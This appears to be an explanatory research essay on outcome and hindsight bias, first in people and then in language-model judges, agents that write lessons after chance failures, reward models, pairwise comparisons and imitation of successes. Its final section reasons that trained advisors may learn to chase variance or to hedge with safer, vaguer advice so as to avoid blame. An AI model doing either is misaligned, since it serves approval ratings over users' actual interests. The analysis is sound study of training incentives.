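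The 1979 proof shows that even a very noisy signal has some value if it is informative, costs nothing to obtain and is weighted correctly in the contract. The correct weight is small when the rater already knows most of what matters. Experiments suggest that people don't reduce the weight nearly enough in that case.

### Why people give results too much weight

One proposed explanation is that a result draws attention to the arguments on one side. In Baron and Hershey's medical cases, people's ratings of the arguments' importance shifted with the result only when a physician had chosen surgery. The researchers wrote that they couldn't explain why.

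Their gambling experiment produced a similar split. Importance ratings favoured the gamble more after a win than after a loss. When the man had turned the gamble down and then learned how it would have ended, the outcome clearly shifted ratings of his decision but not the importance ratings. Attention can't explain the bias where the importance ratings stayed the same. Even where they did change, people gave them after rating the decision, so some may have adjusted them to fit that rating.

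Another explanation is hindsight bias. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested it with a story about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she believes it won't flood again, and she spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Each of the 169 participants in the analysis read one ending.

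People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer had weaker reasons to rule one out. They also blamed her more and rated her as more negligent, meaning they agreed more strongly that she should have been aware of a substantial risk. With judgments of her reasons and negligence held constant, the ending had no clear remaining effect on blame. Estimates of probability and negligence accounted for only about a third of its effect on punishment. Many people seem to think that worse harm deserves more punishment, even when the person was equally careless.

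In a second experiment, 84 people saw both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. On each measure except punishment, more than 60% rated the two farmers identically; on punishment, 49% did. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the higher probability and negligence ratings in the first experiment were probably errors by people's own standards, since most people give equal ratings when they can compare the endings. But the comparison may have prompted some participants to be consistent, so it doesn't prove that the earlier ratings were mistakes.

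The flood story also leaves more to learn from the result than Baron and Hershey's cases do, because it never states the probability of a flood. A reader who doesn't know how often the river floods can reasonably raise the estimate a little after a flood, although the remark that nobody saw the downpour coming limits how much. Nobes (2023) also found that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, and discusses whether hindsight bias or more rational updating better explains this. The participants always answered the probability questions before the blame question, which may have strengthened the link between their answers. Raised probability estimates are still a plausible source of error in everyday ratings, where people seldom know the exact odds. But they can't fully explain why outcomes affect ratings, because outcomes also changed ratings of gambles on a fair roulette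 wheel with stated odds.

People may also treat luck as a sign of character, as some of Baron and Hershey's students did, but Baron and Hershey's experiments didn't test this directly. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested it more directly with a dice game. One player, the principal, won $6 if a die landed on a winning number. The principal started with one winning number, and another player, the agent, could buy up to four more at 50 cents each. The principal saw how many the agent had bought and could then pay to reduce the agent's earnings.

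Principals punished agents less when they had bought more numbers, but more when the die landed badly. Bad luck raised punishment as much as a large drop in the agent's effort (1.4 standard deviations) would have. Outsiders who had no money riding on the die, and who had to pay to punish, showed a bias of the same relative size, so disappointment at losing the $6 doesn't explain the bias well. Envy doesn't explain the outsiders' behaviour well either, because they earned less than half as much as the agents whichever way the die fell.

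Brownback and Kuhn then asked 100 other people to guess how many numbers an agent bought on average over 13 rounds. The guessers saw one round, including the purchase and the roll, and earned a dollar for an accurate guess. The roll contained no information about the agent's other purchases, yet guesses were 0.16 numbers higher on average after a win. The guessers seem to have thought that lucky agents were more generous or hardworking in general. That belief differs slightly from thinking that some people are born lucky, but it could have the same effect on an advisor's reputation.

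But that belief probably explains only part of the punishment. A bad roll lowered guesses by about as much as a drop in effort of 0.25 standard deviations, far less than the 1.4 for punishment. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people doing different tasks.

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people apply a useful rule too widely. In everyday life, a bad result is often a sign of a bad decision, because the judge rarely knows everything the decision maker knew. People learn to rely on results, perhaps partly by seeing others punished when reasonable decisions turn out badly, and they keep doing so even when the result adds no information about the decision. In the earlier example, this would mean moving from 50% to 62% or 29% even after seeing enough to grade the decision.

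Brownback and Kuhn favour a related account, citing a model by Gurdal and colleagues in which people who can see an agent's effort respond as if they were in the more familiar situation where it is hidden. They also suggest that people may count the same evidence twice. In the dice game, the purchase already shows the agent's effort exactly, but a principal might treat the roll as a second, independent clue.

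This explanation fits more of the evidence than the others. It accounts for outcome effects in gambles with stated odds and among outsiders with nothing at stake, as well as the mistaken guesses about lucky agents. But it is harder to test, because a general habit of trusting results would be compatible with almost any outcome effect. In one version of the dice game, principals reacted to a revealed win as strongly in later rounds as in earlier ones. An old habit would produce this pattern, but other explanations would also predict it.

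Whether a bad result is fair evidence against an advisor depends on what else the rater knows. A user who received only a recommendation, with no reasons or odds, has good grounds to think less of the advisor when the advice fails, but a reviewer who has the full conversation and reliable odds does not.

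## Do language models judge and learn from decisions in the same way?

Many of the ratings that developers use to train models now come from language models, not people. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that a model judge's biases can influence the development of later models. Models also learn from results more directly. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending a firm's invoices. Some agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next. If a sound decision fails by chance, the agent may write that it should decide differently next time.

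A model could show hindsight bias in its probability estimates or outcome bias in its ratings of decisions. A result can also change what the model chooses next. Evidence of one effect doesn't prove the others. An agent might rate its last decision as sound and still switch tools, for example because it predicts that the same fault will recur.

### Estimates of how probable a result was

Whether a higher estimate is a mistake depends on the question. If a model reads that a glass fell and broke, and someone asks how likely it is that the glass broke, the model should answer close to 100%. If someone instead asks how likely a break had seemed beforehand, the model should give the answer it would have given without knowing the result.

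*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates these questions experimentally. Models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash read about 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. They first estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing the result. In other sessions, they read that one outcome had happened. In some of these sessions they were asked the original question again, and in others they were asked to predict from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. The hindsight measure is how much these later predictions exceed the first estimates.

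Jhang mainly tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce several biases, and it did not reliably reduce them. The situations come from a public dataset, so the outcomes may have been in a model's training data. If so, even the model's first estimate could reflect hindsight.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which reports an earlier test, counted a shift towards the true value as hindsight bias. Jhang cites Matsuura and colleagues' *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026), which reported that knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments of patients' timelines in a way consistent with hindsight. Such a shift isn't always an error. A later blood test can reveal an infection that the patient already had, so a model may be right to revise its view of the earlier illness, but it would be wrong to conclude that the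 first doctor should have known.

### Later knowledge in the description of a case

Deleting the outcome from a case before showing it to a model may not be enough to get an ex-ante judgment. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) audits a common way of testing AI diagnosis, in which a model reads a short description of a patient, orders examinations and names a disease. The description usually comes from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. If the model orders an examination that the patient never had, a simulator invents the result, often with access to the diagnosis.

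People who build these tests have worried most about the simulators and about descriptions that name the disease. Using records from 27,489 emergency admissions, Zhu and colleagues found that giving simulators the diagnosis changed how strongly their laboratory results pointed to it by at most 1.4 percentage points. The patient description mattered far more. When four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same 1,053 patients, they were right 25.4% of the time with a description based on the arrival record and earlier medical history, 39.7% with a summary like those in existing tests, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

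Deleting disease names from every version left these gaps about as wide. The remaining clues included words such as "melena" (black stools containing digested blood), which suggests bleeding in the gut. A doctor who knows the diagnosis may be more likely to mention such a detail, but the patient may also have reported it on arrival. The database has no bedside history recorded at arrival, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. When they repeated the comparison with 1,091 other patients, the gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points.

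Descriptions of advice could have the same problem. A user who describes a bad investment after losing money on it will probably dwell on the warning signs, and removing the sentence about the loss won't remove that emphasis. The original conversation is safer to show a judge because it took place before the result.

But a model may also have learned the result from its training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "parametric leakage", and uses "feature leakage" for later information in the model's input. For example, if a developer asks a new model to rate a share tip from three years ago, its training data may include how the company fared, even if nothing in the conversation mentions it.

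### Ratings of the same act after different results

The closest available test of how outcomes affect models' ratings is in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023). They repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on legal judgment with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro, all released in 2023, and requested 100 responses from each model in each experiment.

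In one experiment, each model estimated the risk of harm and then learned whether any harm had occurred. It then judged the probability again and rated how good the person's reasons had been for expecting no harm, how reckless, negligent and blameworthy the person was, and how much punishment they deserved. The outcome affected all six judgments for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, with effect sizes (d) between 1.43 and 5.97, compared with at most 0.83 among people. Gemini Pro showed clear effects only on the judgments of probability and reasons, but it gave just 28 usable responses.

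These figures exaggerate how much further the models' ratings moved. Cohen's d is larger when individual ratings vary less, and a model's repeated answers resemble one another more than different people's answers do. The average spread was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so the same gap in ratings would produce a d nearly twice as large for the models.

In the other experiment, each model saw both endings before judging. GPT-4 put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 usable responses, and its negligence ratings no longer clearly differed. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. A result can therefore affect a model's blame ratings without affecting its probability estimates. Seeing both endings helped the other models less consistently. Claude 2.1 still gave clearly different negligence ratings, and most of Llama 2's judgments depended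 on the ending more than before.

Neither experiment tests outcome bias as cleanly as Baron and Hershey's experiments did, because the model didn't know the true odds and had to judge blame and punishment instead of the quality of the decision-maker's thinking.

A brief literature search found no study in which current models rate identical decisions with different results. In related research on model judges, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it, but they didn't vary how the choice turned out. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists "fallacy oversight" among judges' biases, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses the same list. A judge with this bias overlooks faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct, such as the claim that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has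 fewer digits. Like outcome bias, this gives bad reasoning credit for a good result, but the judge can check the arithmetic for itself, whereas the result of a gamble depends on chance.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. A researcher could describe the same decision, with stated odds, to a model in two sessions, reveal a success in one and a failure in the other, and compare the model's ratings of the decision. New cases would be better than the famous heart bypass case, because the model's training data may include that experiment and the answer psychologists consider correct.

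### Lessons from good and bad luck

There is better evidence on how results affect models' later choices. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a chance result can change an agent's next decision through a lesson a model writes. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse tool 50% to 70%.

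Nakayashiki then scripted a previous run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. One more result should hardly matter with such long records. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

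A model read the script and wrote a lesson, following instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents that has one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and one saved note, which was either a lesson or, for comparison, an irrelevant fact. It named the tool it would use first. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis plan before testing 11 models, which gave about 90,000 answers in total.

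After a chance failure of the better tool, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time if they had read the lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4% with either the irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. All of these sessions included information about the failure, so that information alone had almost no effect. The lesson from the failure also had little effect when the previous run had succeeded, with models choosing the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

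To isolate the effect of luck, Nakayashiki calculated how much more often models chose the worse tool after a failure than after a success. The main result is the difference between that increase with the matching lesson and with the irrelevant note:

(11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 percentage points (95% CI 9.7 to 12.6)

A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect. Models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Good luck might still mislead models in other settings, because the log in every task here made the worse tool's poor record obvious. For failed runs, ReasoningBank also instructs the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that there was something to fix. The scripted agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. Nakayashiki didn't test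 which of these differences mattered.

The effect varied widely between models. Six showed a clear effect: Qwen 3.8 Max (35.2 points), DeepSeek V4 Pro (27.7), Mistral Large 4 (16.6), Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (12.5 each) and Grok 4.7 (10.5). For the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 points or more. Three of those, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never chose the worse tool in the conditions behind the main result. The estimates for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were 4.7 and 3.1 points. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results don't show whether the more resistant models wrote better lessons or read them more critically.

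Some of the switching may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, a model could suspect that the better tool still had a fault, and the effect was 18.1 points. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so choosing the worse tool was clearly a mistake. The effect there was 4.2 points. Even in the first half, though, the lesson contained no evidence that the model didn't already have, so models with the lesson had no good reason to switch more often than models with the irrelevant note.

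### How a lesson changes the next choice

A model can write a lesson that changes the next choice without criticising the last one. In one case, Qwen wrote that an agent should try the other backup tool if the first one fails. This is sensible advice for the rest of the same run, but the fresh session applied it to the start of the next run and chose the worse tool, even though failures were independent according to the log. Grok went further and wrote that a tool's historical success rate is "a weak tie-break, not a health check". Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool.

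So a switch doesn't prove that the model rated the earlier decision as bad. The lesson may have described the decision as a mistake, or the model may have misapplied a recovery step in the later session. Nakayashiki didn't measure how often each happened. The study also didn't include a note that only restated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

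Simple obedience to the memory doesn't explain the effect either. Nakayashiki tried a note that told the model to use the worse tool on every run and gave no reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool in only four. Yet both switched in more than a tenth of cases after reading their own lessons from a chance failure. Testing these agents only with planted commands would have missed the problem.

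Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, not to treat a single result as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

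| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Lesson, three added sentences | Lesson, neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
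| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The neutral instruction reduced the average more, but the added sentences worked better for Grok, and neither clearly helped Mistral. The neutral instruction both changed the wording and included an invitation to change nothing, so it is unclear which mattered more.

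These percentages don't indicate how often working agents make such mistakes. Each model read one lesson once and chose between two tools with the complete record available. Real agents accumulate many lessons and often lack reliable odds, which could make the effect larger or smaller. The study also included only failures that revealed nothing lasting about a tool. If a tool had broken, an agent that dismissed the first failure as bad luck would keep using it, and Nakayashiki didn't test whether the two changes make that more likely.

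## Do lucky and unlucky ratings average out in training?

Some agents in Nakayashiki's experiment switched to a worse tool after a single unlucky failure. A reward model learns from thousands of ratings, so good and bad luck may cancel out, depending largely on whether the developer trains on ratings, comparisons, or examples of success.

### When unfair ratings still produce sound advice

Suppose everyone who follows a recommendation comes back to rate it, and the rating depends only on the money. A user who breaks even gives 5 points, and every $1,000 gained or lost adds or subtracts one point. Long Shot then gets 8.0 after a win and 4.9 after a loss, although the advice was the same both times. The averages are:

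Steady: 5.30

Frequent Winner: 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 4.96

Long Shot: 0.2 × 8.0 + 0.8 × 4.9 = 5.52

This is the order of the plans' expected values, and any rating that rises linearly with the user's benefit gives the same order on average. If the rating is a + b × payoff, with b above zero, the average rating is a + b × expected value.

Suppose raters give some weight to the reasoning as well as the outcome, so that each rating is a fair grade plus a bonus or penalty for luck. The bonus or penalty is proportional to how far the payoff was above or below its expected value. That difference averages zero, so the bias makes single ratings less reliable but doesn't change which advice gets the highest average rating.

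A reward model can learn these averages. If a developer trains it to predict ratings and penalises the square of each error, its best prediction is the average rating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any "hidden context", their term for information that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. One of their examples is the rater's identity. The result of a gamble also fits the definition, because the rater knows it and the reward model doesn't.

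The argument fails if unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating than happy ones. It also fails if ratings don't rise in a straight line, for example because they level off after large gains.

### How many cases it takes

Luck takes a lot of data to average out when it has a large effect on results. Long Shot's standard deviation (how far results typically fall from their average) is $3,100 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = $1,240, where $3,100 is the gap between its two possible results. That is more than five times the $220 by which Long Shot's expected value exceeds Steady's.

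The typical error in an average of n independent cases, known as the standard error, is $1,240 / √n. For the $220 gap to equal two standard errors:

n = (2 × 1,240 / 220)² ≈ 127

A developer would therefore need about 130 rated cases of Long Shot to show that it is better than Steady. After ten cases, there is still a 38% chance that Long Shot's average payoff is below Steady's. After 130, the chance is about 2%. By the same standard, it takes only about 22 cases to show that Frequent Winner is worse than Steady, because the gap is wider ($340) and the standard deviation is smaller ($784).

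Luck also has to be independent across cases to average out. If 130 users buy shares in the same week and the market crashes, their ratings mostly reflect the same bad luck, so averaging them doesn't remove it. A reward model also seldom gets 130 ratings of the same answer to the same question, so it has to generalise from similar cases, where the odds may differ.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small language model to do simulated office work with unreliable tools. Random tool faults explained 33% to 38% of the variation in reward between attempts at the same task at the start of training, and 44% to 53% after 100 training steps.

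In another condition the tools worked, but the grader wrongly failed one in ten correct attempts. The model made eight attempts at each task, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. Of the groups with eight correct attempts, 56% contained at least one wrongly failed attempt, so training pushed the model away from some correct work. Yet the models reached 88.0% success on tests without errors, close to the 89.9% of models trained with an accurate grader. Because the errors affected correct attempts at random, they lowered the average reward for success without changing which behaviour earned more.

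Sakib also tried giving all eight attempts the same random events, so that luck would affect them equally. With tool faults, this raised average final success from 61.8% to 66.8%. But there were only three pairs of training runs, and the method didn't meet the criterion Sakib had set in advance for faster learning. With grading errors, it made no clear difference.

### Learning probabilities from single results

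Forecasting offers a more direct test of averaging, because each event either happens or doesn't, whatever its probability was. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B to forecast real events and rewarded it after the events using proper scoring rules, which give the best average score when the stated probability is the true one. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, improved by 27%. Its calibration error, the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell by half. The model therefore learned something about the odds from single results that were each partly luck.

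Whether lucky and unlucky ratings average out can depend on the training algorithm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. Two common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated forecasts, with an average calibration error of at most 0.04. A third, GRPO, produced extremely overconfident forecasts, with an error of 0.29.

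GRPO compares several answers to the same question and divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's guesses already cluster around 80%. If the event happens, a slightly higher guess gets a little more reward. If it doesn't, the higher guess loses about four times as much, because the logarithm falls more steeply there. The gains are four times as frequent as the losses, so they balance and the guesses stay near 80%.

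But the spread of rewards is also about four times as large when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by this spread makes the gains and losses the same size, so the more frequent gains push the guesses up. In a simulation where Bereket and Leskovec knew the true odds, GRPO drove forecasts to the highest available probability for events more likely than not, and to the lowest for the rest. When they removed the division, the forecasts became well calibrated.

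### Comparisons record who won, but not by how much

Training on comparisons discards the size of gains and losses even earlier, when the judge labels the pair. Suppose two users ask the same question and follow different plans, and a judge who sees both results picks the one with the larger payoff. If the results are independent, the plans win at these rates:

| Plan | Against Steady | Against Frequent Winner | Against Long Shot | Average |
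|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | – | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Frequent Winner | 60% | – | 48% | 54% |
| Long Shot | 20% | 52% | – | 36% |

Long Shot beats Frequent Winner whenever it pays out, which happens 20% of the time. It also does better when both lose money, which happens another 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4), because it loses $100 and Frequent Winner loses $1,000.

The majority results form a cycle. Frequent Winner usually beats Steady, Steady usually beats Long Shot, and Long Shot beats Frequent Winner slightly more than half the time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this a crucial problem with preferring whichever policy wins more often, because there may be no best policy by that standard.

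A standard reward model can't represent a cycle, because it gives each plan a single score. With equal numbers of each comparison, training adjusts the scores until each plan's average predicted win rate matches its actual one:

average win rate of A = average of σ(r(A) − r(B)) over the options B that A meets

The right side rises with A's own score, so a plan with a higher average win rate ends up with a higher score. The solution for the three plans is 0 for Steady, −0.16 for Frequent Winner and −0.66 for Long Shot, where only the differences matter. Long Shot, the best plan, comes last, and Frequent Winner, which loses money, comes second. More data would make these scores more precise without correcting the order.

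An option's average win rate is called its Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training on comparisons ranks options by Borda count when there is hidden context. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training on users' comparisons makes it mention the grants less. The few students who need them lose far more than the others gain. Long Shot has the same pattern of many small losses and a few large gains, but luck rather than income determines who gains.

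### Can a better method recover the missing information?

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover expected values from comparisons alone. For example, if Long Shot paid $1,000 instead of $3,000, its expected value would drop from $520 to $120, below Steady's $300. But every win rate in the table would stay the same, because $1,000 still beats $600. The developer therefore couldn't tell from the comparisons whether Long Shot was the best plan.

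Comparisons do give the right order if luck is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Two funds with equally variable returns would satisfy this condition, and the one with the higher expected return would win more often. The three plans don't satisfy it, because Steady's outcome doesn't depend on luck and Long Shot's depends on it heavily.

In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, unequal luck badly distorted the ranking. Options were numbered from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were always worth their own number, and the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. Each option's expected value therefore equalled its number, but the learned scores closely followed Borda counts, which rank the best option, worth 1 on average, level with a safe option worth 0.45. The researchers also proved that the learned order can be wrong without a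 cycle, even when a majority picks the option with the higher expected value in every pair.

The ranking also depends on which options the developer compares. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate answers can change the learned scores, and language models often write the same advice in several ways. If the comparisons included three wordings of Frequent Winner and one each of the other plans, Frequent Winner would rank first despite being the worst plan. Its average win rate would be 52%, compared with 50% for Steady and 44% for Long Shot.

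Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of options before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks options by how many of these votes they win. Here every plan wins one majority vote and loses one, so all three tie.

Newer methods allow cycles instead of forcing the options into one order. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that look for a mix of behaviours that no rival would beat on average. For the three plans, that mix is Frequent Winner 71% of the time, Long Shot 24% and Steady 5%. It would earn about $110 on average, much less than recommending Steady every time. Such a method resolves the cycle but can't restore the missing amounts. Simpler methods may not settle on a mix. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) proved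 that repeatedly reinforcing the winner of a random pair can itself cycle.

Recording the size of each win would solve the problem. If the judge reported how many dollars better one result was than the other, Long Shot's average margin over Steady would be 0.2 × $2,700 − 0.8 × $400 = $220, which is the difference in expected value. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that when margins are differences in reward, their method favours whatever has the highest average reward.

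Inconsistent judges can also preserve some information about the size of differences between results. Suppose a judge picks the better result with probability σ(difference / $3,000), which is 52% for a difference of $300 and 71% for $2,700. The average win rates become 53% for Long Shot, 51% for Steady and 47% for Frequent Winner, which is the right order. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a related guarantee for people with different tastes. The guarantee limits how far the Borda winner's average benefit can fall below the best available, but it weakens as people's choices respond more sharply to differences in benefit. Few people would hesitate between gaining $300 and losing $100, so inconsistency is unlikely to preserve much information about size when judges compare amounts of money.

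The other way to avoid the problem is for judges to compare the decisions instead of the results. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object that the usual model of human preferences can favour lucky bad choices, "like buying a lottery ticket". They propose that people prefer the behaviour with less regret, meaning the expected value it gives up compared with the best choice. Long Shot's regret is $0, Steady's is $220 and Frequent Winner's is $560, whatever happens afterwards. Their model predicted people's preferences better than the usual one in a simple driving game. That game involved no chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people would ignore luck, and the experiments on outcome bias suggest that many wouldn't.

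### Imitating the winners

Developers can also skip ratings and comparisons and train a model to imitate only the attempts that succeeded. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language-model agents. The method makes sense when success depends mainly on skill, as when a program passes its tests.

When the plans are gambles, keeping only the top cases favors lucky results. Imagine 15 users, five for each plan, whose results match the odds exactly. One Long Shot user gains $3,000, three Frequent Winner users gain $600 each, and all five Steady users gain $300 each. The other six lose money. The top four cases are the three Frequent Winner users and the one Long Shot user who gained money. An advisor that recommended plans in the same proportions would earn its users 0.75 × (−$40) + 0.25 × $520 = $100 on average, down from $260 when it recommended the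 three plans equally often.

Repeating the process makes the advice worse. If the developer again keeps only cases that gained more than $300, the next advisor recommends Frequent Winner 90% of the time, and users gain an average of $16. After a third round, the advisor recommends it 96% of the time, and users lose about $20 on average.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, identified this problem in Decision Transformers, models that learn to predict which action came before a given total reward. When a user asks for a high reward, the model takes an action that often preceded one in its data. In their simplest test, one action always gave a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gave 1 but averaged −2.5. When asked for a reward of 1, the model would choose the gamble a third of the time, so its average reward would be −0.17. Unlimited data wouldn't help, because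 the gamble did precede a third of the rewards of 1.

The remedy was to group attempts by behaviour and label each one with its group's average reward instead of its own. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the tiles that appear depend on luck, this raised the best success rate from 57% to 81%. Training the original method on 20 times as much data had made no difference.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high reward in a game against an opponent may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier correction based on worst-case rewards is accurate only in games without chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the general warning that asking for a high reward favours actions with very good best cases over actions with a high average.

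The most complete analysis is by Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. After imitating successes, the new probability of choosing an option is:

new probability = old probability × (option's success rate / overall success rate)

Russo proves that exact imitation never lowers the overall success rate. In the example, where success means a gain above $300, imitation raises the success rate from 27% to 50% but lowers the average payoff from $260 to $100. The imitation works as intended, but this definition of success is wrong for a user who cares about average payoff.

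Changing the threshold doesn't reliably fix this. If success means making any profit, the share of users who succeed rises from 60% to 78%, but the average payoff still falls, to $211. If success means making more than $600, only Long Shot remains. That happens to be the best plan, but it would still be the only one left if it paid out one time in 20 and had an expected value of only $55.

Higher thresholds can help. Russo simulated 100 options, one of which reliably gave a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 each averaged 0.5, with widely spread results. Moderately high thresholds picked out the reliable option well. Very high ones favoured the volatile options, which occasionally scored even higher, and performance fell below its starting level.

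Russo also describes a label that preserves expected value. The developer rescales payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and marks each case as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled payoff. If −$1,000 becomes 0 and $3,000 becomes 1, Steady succeeds 32.5% of the time, Frequent Winner 24% and Long Shot 38%. One round of imitation raises the average payoff from $260 to $302, and further rounds move the advisor closer to always recommending Long Shot. Progress is slow because the success rates are similar. In Russo's own example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

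Imitating only successes also discards the good decisions in failed attempts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* examined 20 failed attempts by hand and classified at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. In its method, a language model marks each step as worth imitating or not, so that an agent can learn from the sound steps in a failed attempt. This could preserve good decisions that had unlucky outcomes, provided that information about the failure doesn't bias the model that marks the steps.

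## When would a trained advisor gamble, and when would it hedge?

Whether an advisor learns by imitating successful cases or from ratings, the definition of success determines which plan it learns to recommend. Some rating habits encourage variance chasing, in which the advisor prefers a wider spread of results than the user's interests justify. Others encourage hedging, in which it avoids blame by choosing safer options or giving vaguer advice than those interests justify.

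### Where users set the bar

Suppose users give a thumbs-up whenever they haven't lost money. Steady then earns approval 100% of the time, Frequent Winner 60% and Long Shot 20%. An advisor trained to maximize approval would always recommend Steady, although Long Shot makes $220 more on average.

Now suppose users approve only of a gain of at least $500. They would never approve of Steady, but would still approve of Frequent Winner 60% of the time and Long Shot 20% of the time. The advisor would now recommend Frequent Winner, the only plan that loses money on average. As with imitation, it would recommend Long Shot only if the required gain were above $600.

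The general pattern is easiest to see when results follow a bell curve. If an option has mean m and standard deviation s, and users approve of any result above a bar T, then:

P(approval) = Φ((m − T) / s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A wider spread lowers the chance of approval when the bar is below the mean and raises it when the bar is above the mean. For example, two funds might both gain $300 on average, one with a standard deviation of $100 and the other $500. If users only want to avoid a loss, the steadier fund earns approval 99.9% of the time and the other 73%. If they want $500, the steadier fund earns approval 2% of the time and the other 34%.

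An advisor would learn to hedge from users who are easily satisfied and to gamble from users who expect more than a sensible plan usually delivers.

### Bonuses, penalties and the ends of the scale

Most raters don't just check whether a result clears a bar. Suppose a rater gives the advice a fair grade q and adds a fixed bonus b if it succeeds. If the probability of success is p, the expected rating is:

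p(q + b) + (1 − p)q = q + bp

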